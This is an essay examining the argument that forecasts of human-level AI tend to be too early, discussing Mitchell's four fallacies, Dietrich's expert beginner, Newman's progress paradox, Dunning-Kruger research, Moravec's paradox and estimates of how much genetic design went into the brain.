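# Why human-level AI might be harder than it looks: unseen skills, rare cases and the last ten percent

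## The argument in outline and who makes it

Human-level AI is AI that can do essentially all human cognitive work at least as well as people can. Researchers have tried to predict its arrival since the 1950s. Some of them, along with some writers outside the field, argue that such predictions tend to be too early. They point out that nobody has a full list of what human intelligence consists of, so anyone who estimates the remaining work is likely to leave part of it out.

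AI has passed one test of skill after another, yet some close observers concluded from each success that more was left to do than they had thought. The programmer Steve Newman tried to explain this in *the ai progress paradox* (2023), when language models were passing the bar exam and he still expected human-level AI to take decades. He argued that people can see the full size of some problems only after solving part of them. Early computer scientists assumed that a machine would have to master thinking in general before it could play chess, since every chess player they knew was a person. Programmers then built decent chess programs that worked by searching through possible moves, which showed that chess required much less than general thinking. Newman drew a similar conclusion from the high mark that OpenAI's GPT-4 got in a school biology exam, which apparently required only a huge stock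 of facts and some shallow reasoning.

Critics call this moving the goalposts. Newman largely accepts the charge, but replies that people can find out a goal was incomplete only by reaching it. In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025), he compares AI to the films shown at an annual computer graphics conference he used to attend. Each year the animated figures looked real to him, until the next year's films had hair that moved properly and the old ones looked like cartoons.

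The argument still has defenders after a year of much larger successes. Gautam Mukunda's *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) starts from OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The solution took 88 hours and came three years after the company was reporting that its models were good at grade-school mathematics. Mukunda objects to projecting that trend forward, arguing that the more one knows, the harder it is to learn more.

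### What the forecasts are about

A timeline is a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive, usually given as probabilities spread over many years. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Human-level AI is often called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a term people use loosely. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disputed claims that AGI had already arrived. One came from the commentator Dean Ball, who had suggested that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, met OpenAI's definition, which requires systems to outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, has a stricter definition, which requires them to do the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including projects that take months.

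The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports two forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from the same panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The institute defined AGI as a system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The median forecast for AGI was 2050, twenty years later, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These AGI dates assume that it comes before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely.

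A definition can go further and require every cognitive ability people have, whether or not anyone pays for it. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) list ten faculties, from perception and memory to social cognition. They suspect that a serious weakness in even one would leave a system unable to do some things most people can do. They give no date, but under such a definition the date would depend on whichever faculty AI acquired last.

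Luke Muehlhauser made a similar point about occupations in a 2016 study of AI timelines for the Open Philanthropy Project. He proposed calling a machine human-level if, after six months' training or less, it could match the median worker in 95% of occupations at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He said someone worried about jobs might prefer a threshold of 70% of occupations at human cost. Whatever the threshold, he thought the machine would probably be vastly superhuman at many other jobs by the time it reached human level at the last one required.

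Differing definitions of AGI do not explain all the disagreement. In February 2026, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, a much earlier date than the institute's experts gave, even though the Metaculus definition also requires robotic skills. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls that definition too strict because of this requirement.

### The premises

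Step by step, the argument for expecting forecasts to be early runs like this:

1. Forecasters judge the remaining distance by the skills they can see. Mostly these are the skills that benchmarks measure, and Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the benchmarks for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking). *How partial mastery hides what is left to learn* tests this premise, starting from the "expert beginner", who stops improving because they take a plateau for mastery.
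2. Much human skill is invisible to the people who have it. They exercise it reliably and cannot say how. *Perception and common sense* and *Taste and judgement* look for such skills and ask how many of them machines still lack.
3. The invisible part is large and slow to build. The evidence on size is in *The long tail of rare skills and situations*, and the evidence on slowness in *The last ten percent of a project*.
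4. Nothing lets AI skip the invisible part or speed through it. *Whether AI can work around the missing skills* deals with this.

If all four hold, forecasts of human-level AI tend to be too early. *Whether forecasts of AI have in fact been too early* checks this against past forecasts.

Overlooking some of the skills that human-level AI requires can make a forecast too early, but not too late. Human-level AI arrives only when AI has acquired the last required skill. A forecaster who knows only some of the skills, and dates those correctly, will predict the year in which AI acquires the last of them. The true date is either the same or later, depending on when AI acquires the overlooked skills.

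This looks close to a proof if we assume that forecasters date the visible skills correctly, but lately they have often dated them too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected slower progress than occurred. Such an error can cancel or outweigh the effect of leaving out the invisible skills. The notation also doesn't show how far apart the two maxima are. If a single general way of learning picks up many skills at once, the last invisible skill may arrive a few months after the last visible one, and then the bias is real but too small to matter much. The size of the bias therefore depends largely on whether AI can skip or speed up the invisible part.

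Some forecasters also work without a list of skills. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, extrapolate several measures of how much AI speeds up AI research, and expect a system that can replace the best human researchers in 2027. If hidden skills have been holding AI back all along, past growth already reflects their effect, so extrapolating that growth accounts for them. Someone who objects to such a forecast has to believe that the skills AI still lacks are harder to acquire than the ones it already has. Newman holds roughly this view. In *35 Thoughts*, he suspects that people poorly understand what it takes to go from a day's project to one lasting a month or a year, and that they discount the skills involved. He presents this only as a suspicion, which seems appropriate.

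### Mitchell's four fallacies

The best-known academic statement of the argument is *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) by Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. It came out about a year and a half before ChatGPT and mentions GPT-3 as a supposed step toward general intelligence. The paper is now a historical document, though people still repeat most of its reasoning.

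Mitchell begins with a cycle in which an apparent breakthrough leads researchers to predict rapid progress, governments and companies invest heavily, progress stalls, and the money and jobs go away. People in the field call the good years AI spring and the bad years AI winter. The first winter came in the 1970s, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown how limited early neural networks were and official reviews in Britain and the United States had reached very negative conclusions. The second began at the end of the 1980s and bears more directly on hidden skills. Companies had invested in "expert systems", programs that followed rules written by human specialists. These often failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists had relied on knowledge they did not know they were using, so it never got into the rules. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, someone advised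 her to keep the term "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. In 2021 she thought the cycle would probably continue, though no winter has come since.

Mitchell traces the overconfidence of each AI spring to four mistakes. One is to assume that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any advance in the first is progress towards the second. Admirers said this of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, then of its Watson system, then of GPT-3. Mitchell borrows her reply from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose brother Stuart compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. The comparison assumes the point in dispute, because better climbing will never get a monkey to the moon, but people disagree about whether better language models will lead to general intelligence.

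Another mistake Mitchell describes is to assume that tasks are as easy or hard for a machine as they are for people. She cites Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, who held that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than a tenth of a second, about the time it takes to recognise one's mother. She also cites Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, who thought in 2016 that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Her third example is the claim by DeepMind researchers that the board game Go is one of the most challenging domains, to which the psychologist Gary Marcus replied that charades is far harder for a machine. Mitchell connects this mistake with Moravec's paradox, the observation that effortless human abilities are often the hard ones to build. Her explanation, which is almost word for word the second premise,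 is that people are largely unconscious of the complexity of their own thinking.

The third fallacy comes from naming programs and tests after human abilities. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained of "wishful mnemonics", as when a programmer names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND and then believes that the program understands. He recommended calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understood. Mitchell found the same habit in IBM's claim that Watson could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and in the names of benchmarks. Models had beaten human scores on tests named for reading comprehension and language understanding, and headlines said that computers were getting better at reading than people. But a model can do well on many such tests through shortcuts, which are statistical patterns in the questions that point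 to the right answer, so a forecaster who trusts the names will credit machines with skills that none has acquired.

The last fallacy Mitchell describes is that intelligence is all in the brain. Allen Newell and Simon had proposed that a system for manipulating symbols, something much like a digital computer, has everything it needs for general intelligent action. Mitchell thinks that nearly all AI research has assumed a mind can do without a body, and that people who hope to upload their brains to computers take this assumption to its extreme. If she is right, the invisible part of intelligence includes whatever comes from having a body, and systems trained on text might never acquire it.

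Some of Mitchell's 2021 argument has aged badly. She named carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, but in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) she grants that AI can converse on seemingly any topic, and lists gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad among its achievements. Systems without bodies did all this, which counts against her argument about the fourth fallacy. Her case now rests on how uneven AI's abilities are. She cites an experiment in which Apple researchers added an irrelevant detail to simple word problems, such as that five of the kiwis in a pile were smaller than average, and every model they tested did substantially worse. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports her view that researchers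 also lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition. This is a weaker argument for later dates than the one she made in 2021, because bad measurement would make forecasts unreliable but not necessarily too early.

As of December 2026, AI systems solve problems that had defeated mathematicians for generations. Lifland and colleagues report METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of help from AI. Yet the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that it is "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, and that current models lack basic learning capabilities. Any skill still missing must be one that office jobs require but solving the Navier–Stokes problem does not.

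## How partial mastery hides what is left to learn

People who have learned part of a skill are often bad at judging how much of it is left. *How Developers Stop Learning*, an essay by the programmer Erik Dietrich on his blog DaedTech, describes, for example, how some learners improve quickly, level off, and assume this is because they have reached the top. Dietrich calls them expert beginners. If people who forecast AI misjudge intelligence in the same way, they will underestimate how much work remains.

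### Dietrich's expert beginner

Dietrich's main example is his own bowling. Most bowlers put a thumb and two fingers in the ball and practise a throw that starts wide and hooks into the middle. He had no patience for that, so he ignored the holes, twisted his elbow and flung the ball down the lane. Within a few months of joining an after-work league, he had raised his average to about 160 out of 300. Then he stopped improving. A former manager, one of the better bowlers in the league, told him he had got all he could out of that throw. To improve further, he would need a different ball and a proper grip, his scores would get much worse at first, and it would take a good while just to get back to 160. Dietrich bought the ball but left the job almost immediately and has hardly bowled since, so we don't know whether the proper method would have taken him further.

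In a sequel, *How Software Groups Rot*, he describes the expert beginner as someone stuck at a local maximum who believes it is the global one. At a local maximum, every small change makes things worse even though something much better exists further away, so small adjustments to a bad throw will never turn it into a good one.

To explain why people get stuck, Dietrich uses a model of learning by Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus, the brothers behind the comparison of the monkey and the moon that Mitchell borrowed. Stuart Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, illustrates its stages with a person learning to drive:

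1. A novice follows rules that need no experience, such as shifting to second gear when the speedometer reaches 10.
2. An advanced beginner has met enough real situations to notice things the rules leave out, and shifts when the engine sounds as if it is racing.
3. A competent driver notices so many things that they become overwhelming, and has to choose which ones matter. On the curve of an off-ramp this driver attends to speed and forgets about gears.
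4. A proficient driver feels at once that the car is going too fast for a wet curve, but still has to decide what to do about it.
5. An expert's foot simply lifts off the accelerator.

Dreyfus thinks that learners start to worry when they become competent. Until then they can blame a failure on the rules they were given. Competent learners choose for themselves what to pay attention to, so they feel responsible when they fail. Dietrich concludes from this, though Dreyfus does not, that advanced beginner is the last stage at which learners can mistake themselves for experts. Advanced beginners have no view of the skill as a whole, whereas competent learners have seen too much of what they lack to make that mistake.

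The mistake is understandable. The easy improvements come first, so progress is fast early on and then slows, whether or not the learner is any good. Dietrich says that if he had been the best bowler in the alley, he could fairly reasonably have thought 160 was the highest possible score. The reasoning only becomes circular later, when the expert beginner decides his way of doing things must be right because he is an expert.

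Little hard evidence supports the model. The original report, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980), *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, did not include an advanced beginner stage. Its stages were novice, competence, proficiency, expertise and mastery. The brothers worked from descriptions, including one man's account of learning to improvise jazz, research on how chess players see the board, and interviews with pilots. They argued that laboratory experiments are too artificial to capture skill. They did not measure how often advanced beginners mistake themselves for experts.

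Dietrich was writing about programmers. When a reader told him that the same thing happens in technical writing, he replied that he imagined it was common but had kept to the field he knew. He thought software was especially prone to it because feedback is so slow. A bowler sees the result of a throw in seconds, but a programmer learns whether a design was any good only over the life of a project, and may have had just ten tries after five years, while still getting promoted. He thought contact with better programmers usually saves people from this, but the lone "tech guy" at a small company never has that contact.

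### Two ways to apply the idea to AI

Dietrich's idea can be extended to AI in two quite different ways. One concerns forecasters. AI researchers may be experts on AI but still beginners about the human mind. If so, they would recognise the parts of intelligence that their systems have reproduced and have little idea of the rest. Mukunda makes much the same complaint in the title of an essay. People who borrow Dietrich's term tend to use it for something else. Yan describes a data scientist whose colleagues are so impressed by simple dashboards that they promote him before he has learned to test a model properly. Geerling (2026), in *Expert Beginners and Lone Wolves will dominate this early LLM era*, uses the term for junior programmers who feel they can build anything with AI tools and do not see the dangers in the code they get.

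People often confuse being able to use a thing with knowing how it works, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out. Someone who is trying to connect a phone to a speaker and asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not a lecture on radio waves. Everyone uses a mind all day, so an intelligent person might easily feel like an expert on intelligence. This applies to critics of AI researchers too, and even to psychologists, who according to *The Flatland Fallacy* are prone to take simple explanations of the mind for real understanding. Dietrich had a manager who bowled better than he did and could tell him what he was missing. Nobody understands human intelligence well enough to do that for AI researchers, so neither the researchers nor their critics know how much is left to learn.

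The idea can also apply to the AI systems themselves. Language models may be like Dietrich's throw, a method that gives quick gains but cannot reach the final goal. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini calls this probably the most common criticism of them. As he describes the critics' argument, you can get nearer the moon by building taller towers, and nearer still in a hot air balloon, but to reach it you have to give up both and build a rocket.

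On this view, a model can look like an expert to people who are not experts. Skycak, in *An LLM is like a Well-Read, Skilled Junior*, says that novices feel outclassed by AI, while people with deep experience in a field see an impressive junior colleague who lacks context. The programmer ezyang (2026) compares an AI agent with a senior engineer hired to lead a multi-year project at a big company. The engineer will start by reading code and documents, questioning people and doing small tasks, while the agent says it can help and starts coding. The agent does look like an advanced beginner here, but ezyang attributes its behavior to the "helpful assistant" role that developers have given these models, and a developer could change that role without inventing a new kind of AI.

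In September 2025 EDUCAUSE Review's *An AI Plateau?* suggested that language models might be the current plateau on a longer climb, but the results since then do not look like a plateau. Dunning and Patton's *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (2026), the transcript of a talk by the psychologist David Dunning, gives the best chatbot's score in April 2025 as 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 specialised questions. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74% for Claude Fable 5.2, using tools. The worst chatbot in Dunning's comparison resembled an expert beginner, since it got 3% right and estimated its score at over 80%. The exam scores show that language models had not reached their ceiling by late 2026, but Dietrich's average also rose steadily before it stopped, so they may still have a ceiling below human level.

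AI developers also have an advantage that the isolated bowler lacks, because they can compare their systems with people. When a system fails at something an ordinary office worker can do, they can see that better performance is possible. That makes it hard to mistake a plateau well below human level for the limit, at least for long.

### Newman's paradox

Newman's *the ai progress paradox* argues that a whole field of research can face a similar problem, in which each difficulty hides the next, so researchers have to deal with them in order and cannot count them in advance. Programmers know this from fixing what seemed to be the last bug and then finding another. Self-driving cars are his main example, but cancer shows the pattern just as well. Researchers first needed drugs that could attack cancer cells. Once they had some, they found that a drug that worked for one patient failed for another,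 and learned that cancer is many diseases with uncontrolled growth in common. They then had to work out how to spare healthy tissue, reach the inside of a solid tumour, and stop tumours from evolving resistance. A researcher from the 1970s would find today's treatments miraculous, but cancer is still the second most common cause of death in the United States.

People working on such a problem can make real progress every year while their estimate of the total work grows faster than the amount they finish. They are like Dreyfus's competent learner, who has improved enough to notice an overwhelming number of things to deal with, and unlike Dietrich's bowler, who has stopped learning.

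In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, Newman compares AI models to the yearly computer graphics films. The films kept adding effects, such as shadows, diffuse lighting, or the play of light on texture, that he had not noticed were missing until he saw them. He thinks gaps in AI models' abilities stay hidden in the same way. At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AGI would have arrived when AI could learn continuously, and Newman could not remember him mentioning that gap before.

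The graphics example can also support the opposite conclusion. The list of missing effects was long but finite, and film-makers can now produce many shots that audiences take for real. Someone who had watched the show for ten years and expected gaps to keep appearing at the same rate forever would have been too pessimistic. Newman's argument gives a reason to expect more gaps in AI than anyone can see now, but no way to estimate how many.

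### What psychologists have found

Dietrich attributes expert beginners partly to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people who are bad at something tend not to know it. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, ran four studies on Cornell University students. In the first, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the psychologists compared their ratings with those of professional comedians. The quarter who agreed least with the comedians scored at the 12th percentile on average, better than about 12% of the students, but put themselves at the 58th. In the second study, 45 students answered 20 logic questions from a law school admissions guide. The bottom quarter also scored at the 12th percentile, but guessed that their scores were at the 62nd. On average, they thought they had answered 14.2 questions correctly when they had answered 9.6.

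Kruger and Dunning's explanation is that doing a thing well takes the same knowledge as judging whether someone else has done it well. They tested this in a third study, in which students took a grammar test and the best and worst were called back some weeks later to mark five other people's tests. The worst students were poorer markers, and they did not lower their opinion of themselves after seeing better answers than their own. The best students, who had underrated themselves, raised their estimates.

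Part of this pattern is probably a statistical artefact. People's guesses about their rank are only loosely related to their real rank, so the guesses of those at the bottom will on average be closer to the middle than their scores are. This effect, called regression to the mean, makes the worst performers look overconfident and the best look modest even if neither group is unusually bad at judging itself. An article in Fortune (2023) adds that comparing students by rank greatly exaggerates the error. The bottom group guessed that they had beaten 62% of the others and the top group guessed 68%, so the groups differed almost entirely in how well they did.

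Kruger and Dunning anticipated this objection. They replied that regression alone should make the top and bottom groups err by similar amounts, and the bottom group erred far more. That reply is weak, because the lopsided result would appear if people in general just thought they were a bit above average. If all the students had guessed the 65th percentile, those at the 12th would have been wrong by 53 points and those at the 86th by only 21.

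Their fourth study is better evidence. They gave 140 students a logic test, then trained half of them in the same kind of logic for about ten minutes before asking everyone to judge their own answers again. The training could not change scores on a test the students had already taken, so if the weak students' overestimates were purely a statistical artefact, they should have remained after the training. Instead, the training helped the weak students see how badly they had done. In his 2025 talk, Dunning argues that critics overlook established research on how to correct for the statistical problem.

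A later experiment fits Dietrich's story better. Sanchez and Dunning (2018), in *Overconfidence among beginners*, had people learn to diagnose imaginary "zombie diseases" from their symptoms. The participants were not overconfident at first, but became so after a few cases, when they had formed wild theories about how to tell the diseases apart and their confidence had risen faster than their accuracy. Further cases contradicted the theories, and confidence levelled off for a time while accuracy slowly improved. Surveys of financial knowledge showed a similar pattern over people's lives, with confidence surging in young adulthood. So a little learning does seem to be worse for self-knowledge than none, as Dietrich supposed. Feedback reduced the overconfidence in the experiment, but a person who predicts human-level AI in thirty years will wait a long time for feedback on that prediction.

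In the study that bears most directly on the mind, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people in 2002 to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood how 48 things such as zippers and can openers work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures like cooking pasta. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. If people have this illusion about everyday objects, they very likely have it about thinking too.

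Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, argue that scientists, too, most often believe they understand more than they do. In one of their examples, Isaac Newton in the 1690s correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was the most probable, but gave a verbal explanation that would have produced wrong answers to slightly different problems. Heck (2026) objects in a reply, *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, that an incomplete explanation is not an illusion as long as scientists treat it as provisional. Shiffrin and colleagues also mention aircraft wings, which engineers design using mathematical models that work well but that they admit they cannot fully explain. This example weakens the argument that human-level AI will arrive late because we do not understand the mind, since the engineers built good wings without a full explanation.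 AI developers may likewise produce skills they could not describe, by training a system until it has them.

None of these experiments tested forecasting. Kruger and Dunning asked students to judge their rank among other students, not how many more years they would need to become good at logic. The studies make it plausible that a forecaster with partial knowledge would feel too sure, but they do not show that the forecaster's predicted date for human-level AI would be too early.

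### Why ignorance alone does not make a forecast early

A forecaster who doesn't know how big a problem is should be less certain in both directions. To conclude that forecasts are too early on average, we must also assume that forecasters allow too little time for the part of the problem they haven't seen.

A small example makes this clearer. Suppose a forecaster lists the skills that AI still lacks and correctly expects the last of them in 2032. Skills missing from the list will delay human-level AI by a further 0, 5 or 25 years, each equally likely, so the average delay is 10 years. If the forecaster says 2032, the forecast is 10 years early on average. If the forecaster says 2042, it is right on average, although the true date might be 2032, 2037 or 2057. The ignorance is exactly the same in both cases. In general,

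average error = (error in dating the visible skills) + (average delay from hidden skills) − (allowance for hidden skills),

where a positive result means that the forecast is too early.

Most forecasters give the date by which they think the odds are even, and this date can stay the same when the average changes. In the example, if the worst possible delay were 55 years instead of 25, the average delay would double to 20 years, but the even-odds date would still be 2037. So a forecaster can discover that the problem might be far larger than it looked, rightly become much less sure, and have no reason to change the date they give.

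Some forecasters evidently do allow for skills that are not yet visible. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a wide range of dates for AGI, which stretched further on the late side than on the early one, though it may still be too narrow. Someone who names a year in the near future with great confidence is more open to the criticism that they assume the visible skills are all there is. Such forecasts are the target of *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate about AI timelines. One debater suggests that language models lack an ability that children have. On this account, children form the idea of a chair largely for themselves and attach the word to it afterwards, whereas language models copy the idea from people. If that is right, and nobody knows how to build the missing ability, it is unreasonable to be sure either that human-level AI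 is close or that it is far away.

Newman's paradox is also hard to sustain once people know about it. He says that dates extrapolated from current abilities are always likely to be optimistic. But a forecaster who expects to push the date back five years by next Christmas ought to push it back five years today. After that correction, new discoveries should move the date earlier about as often as later. The argument therefore applies to forecasters who have corrected too little or not at all, and finding out whether there are many of them would require checking their past forecasts.

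Ignorance about the mind can also make a task look harder than it is, as chess did to early computer scientists. Newman accepts this and warns that AI may master particular tasks unexpectedly quickly. Todd's review of recent predictions suggests that the mistake is still common. Sceptics can be expert beginners too. Someone who carefully learned the weaknesses of one generation of models and then stopped checking would have a confident but outdated idea of what AI cannot do.

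### Moving the goalposts

Newman's treatment of chess and the biology exam could be criticised as unfalsifiable. When a machine does something that people thought required intelligence, he concludes that it did not require much after all. If he would say this whatever the machine did, no achievement could count against his argument. He would be judging a task easy because a machine did it, which reverses the circular reasoning of Dietrich's expert beginner, who thinks his method is right because he is the one using it.

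Newman's argument about chess is well supported. Chess programs could only play chess, so there was evidence besides their play that they lacked general intelligence. His argument about the exam is weaker because it assumes that GPT-4's reasoning was shallow, which the exam result cannot show. He would need to point to other problems, requiring little knowledge but more thought, on which GPT-4 failed.

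People can settle part of the dispute over moving goalposts by agreeing on a definition of AGI first. Anyone who in 2023 held a definition as strict as the Forecasting Research Institute's could keep it when GPT-4 passed an exam. They could still change their minds about how much the exam showed about the distance left to AGI, which is ordinary learning. They would be moving the goalposts if they waited until a system met the definition and then added another requirement.

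It also helps to make claims that could turn out false, as Newman did in 2023. He observed that the tasks models were then mastering needed no background, so a new employee could do them in the first five minutes on the job, and that a qualified person could do them in a few minutes in a single pass. He warned against assuming that models would soon move on to large, open-ended creative work. Three years later OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem after working on it for days, so models are no longer limited to short, single-pass tasks. His point about background has so far held up. Newman wrote in 2025 that current models do everything they do in their first hour on the job, and in 2026 Patel similarly complained that they lack basic learning capabilities.

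The 2025 essay is harder to test. In it, Newman says that current AI is not AGI but that he does not know why, since each candidate for the missing ingredient is debatable. No new result can refute a claim that something unnamed is missing. He also says that AI systems mostly solve very hard mathematics problems "the wrong way", by drawing on an obscure theorem or grinding out a long calculation. He doubts whether solving them with insight is a short step from there, though he adds that this doubt "could be cope".

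Heck recommends that scientists guard against illusions of understanding by preregistration, writing down what they expect before they collect the data. Sceptics about AI could do the same before the next model comes out. They could name a task they think needs the missing ingredient, such as taking over a stranger's half-finished project and running it for three months, and agree that the model's success at it would count against their view.

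## Perception and common sense: skills people use without noticing

People can do many things that they cannot explain. Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". He pointed out that people can recognise a face among a thousand others, usually without knowing how. In an earlier book he had used the example of cycling. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers towards the side of the fall, and for a given lean the curve must get sharper as the bicycle slows, in inverse proportion to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright.

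People listing what AI still has to learn will probably leave out the skills they use without noticing. An accountant's job description mentions tax law but not reading a smudged receipt, which takes perception, or suspecting that a £4,000 taxi fare is a typing error, which takes common sense. Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and causes that lets a person notice what is absurd or missing.

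### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. He explained this by evolution:

1. Natural selection tends to keep improvements, so the longer animals have had a skill, the better its design. They have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, whereas Moravec thought abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old.
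2. The oldest skills work mostly without conscious attention, so they feel effortless. Marvin Minsky made the same point in 1986: "we're least aware of what our minds do best".
3. An engineer who wants to rebuild an old skill has to compete with all that optimisation.
4. Effortless skills will therefore tend to be hard to build, while skills that take people effort may be easy.

The age of a skill cannot be the whole explanation. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds that being better at the skill must also have helped an animal survive and reproduce. A gifted communicator gains little in a species where nobody else can follow. Erdil also has a good explanation of why the paradox surprises people, which is that we judge how hard a task is by how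 far the best people outdo the rest. One mathematician may be ten times as productive as another, but evolution has brought nearly everyone to a similar, very high level of muscle control, so mathematics looks harder than muscle control.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, doubts that there is a paradox to explain. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he argues that nobody has ever tested it. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, and AI researchers ignore two large groups of them. Measuring the brightness of a picture is easy for both people and machines, so it bores researchers. Predicting stock prices or reading an undeciphered script is hard for both, so serious researchers mostly stay away. Most of the remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, which produces a strong negative relationship between difficulty for people and difficulty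 for machines. This seems right, and it makes Moravec's paradox a poor guide to which task AI will master next. But even without a general law, a good number of tasks that people find easy and machines find hard would be enough to support later forecasts for human-level AI.

The evolutionary explanation can also weaken the arguments for late dates that rely on it. If old skills are the hard ones to rebuild, most office work should be easy for AI, because bookkeeping, law, programming and management are all recent inventions. In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, Newman wonders whether evolution ever optimised people for running complex month-long projects, and says that if it didn't, AI might eventually far surpass us at them, as it did in chess.

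Narayanan denies that abstract reasoning is a separate skill and suggests that it may depend on everything animal brains learned to do earlier. If so, a machine without this foundation can reason only in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete, and not in open ones such as law and scientific research. AI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is far beyond chess, but mathematics still has unusually clear rules and answers that a computer can check.

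### How much design went into the brain

Newman tries to estimate how much evolution has optimised the human brain. Human DNA holds a few billion bits, which he treats loosely as design decisions, most of them heavily optimised. Some are junk and some concern the rest of the body, but he thinks that still leaves hundreds of millions of optimised decisions about the brain. He doubts that a language model's design contains nearly as many, and concludes that current AI designs are very crude.

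Geneticists can check part of this by looking for DNA that has changed little over time, because harmful mutations in DNA that matters tend to die out. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) describes a comparison of the human genome with those of 239 other mammals, which found that selection has preserved at least 11.6% of human DNA, or 332 million letters. An earlier estimate was 253 million. So Newman is wrong that evolution has optimised most of the genome, but hundreds of millions is about right for the whole body.

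The brain's share of the preserved DNA is much less certain. Human Protein Atlas' *The human brain proteome* reports that 82% of protein-coding genes are active in the brain. Applying that percentage to the preserved DNA gives about 270 million letters. But most of those genes are also active elsewhere in the body, and only about 3% of protein-coding genes are at least five times as active in the brain as in other tissues. Using 3% gives 10 million letters. Neither figure is a real measurement, partly because much of the preserved DNA lies outside genes and nobody knows what it does. Newman's estimate is near the top of this range, and tens of millions would be just as easy to defend. Counting each letter as a design decision is also generous, since many letters may only keep a protein working.

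Ten million good decisions would still be a lot for AI developers to copy, if they had to. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) shows that the genome can't contain a full plan of the brain. The brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or about 10<sup>14</sup> connections in total. Specifying which neuron a connection leads to takes log<sub>2</sub>(10<sup>11</sup>), or about 37 bits. The full wiring diagram would therefore take 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, roughly half a million times what the genome can hold. The genome must instead contain compact rules for growing a brain.

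Zador and Erdil draw different conclusions from this. Zador, a neuroscientist, thinks the rules build in a great deal. A colt can walk within hours of birth. Deer mice reared by foster mothers of another species still dig their own species' burrows, so they can't have learned the design by watching. Zador thinks this innate structure also lets animals learn fast, and that a machine will need a structure like the brain's to match human abilities. An aeroplane flies faster and higher than any bird, he says, but it can't dive into the water to catch a fish. Erdil thinks the genome has room for the brain's general architecture, its method of learning and some basic instincts, and that experience supplies the rest. If so, developers would need a good way for machines to learn, which might not resemble evolution's.

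Zador's account gives a reason to think that copying is unnecessary. He describes the training of an artificial network as filling the role of both evolution and individual learning, since both extract regularities from the world. This is a problem for Newman's comparison, which counts the results of evolution's optimisation but not those of training. Training set all of GPT-4's adjustable numbers, about 1.8 trillion by the estimate Newman cites, so human engineers made only a tiny fraction of the decisions in the finished system.

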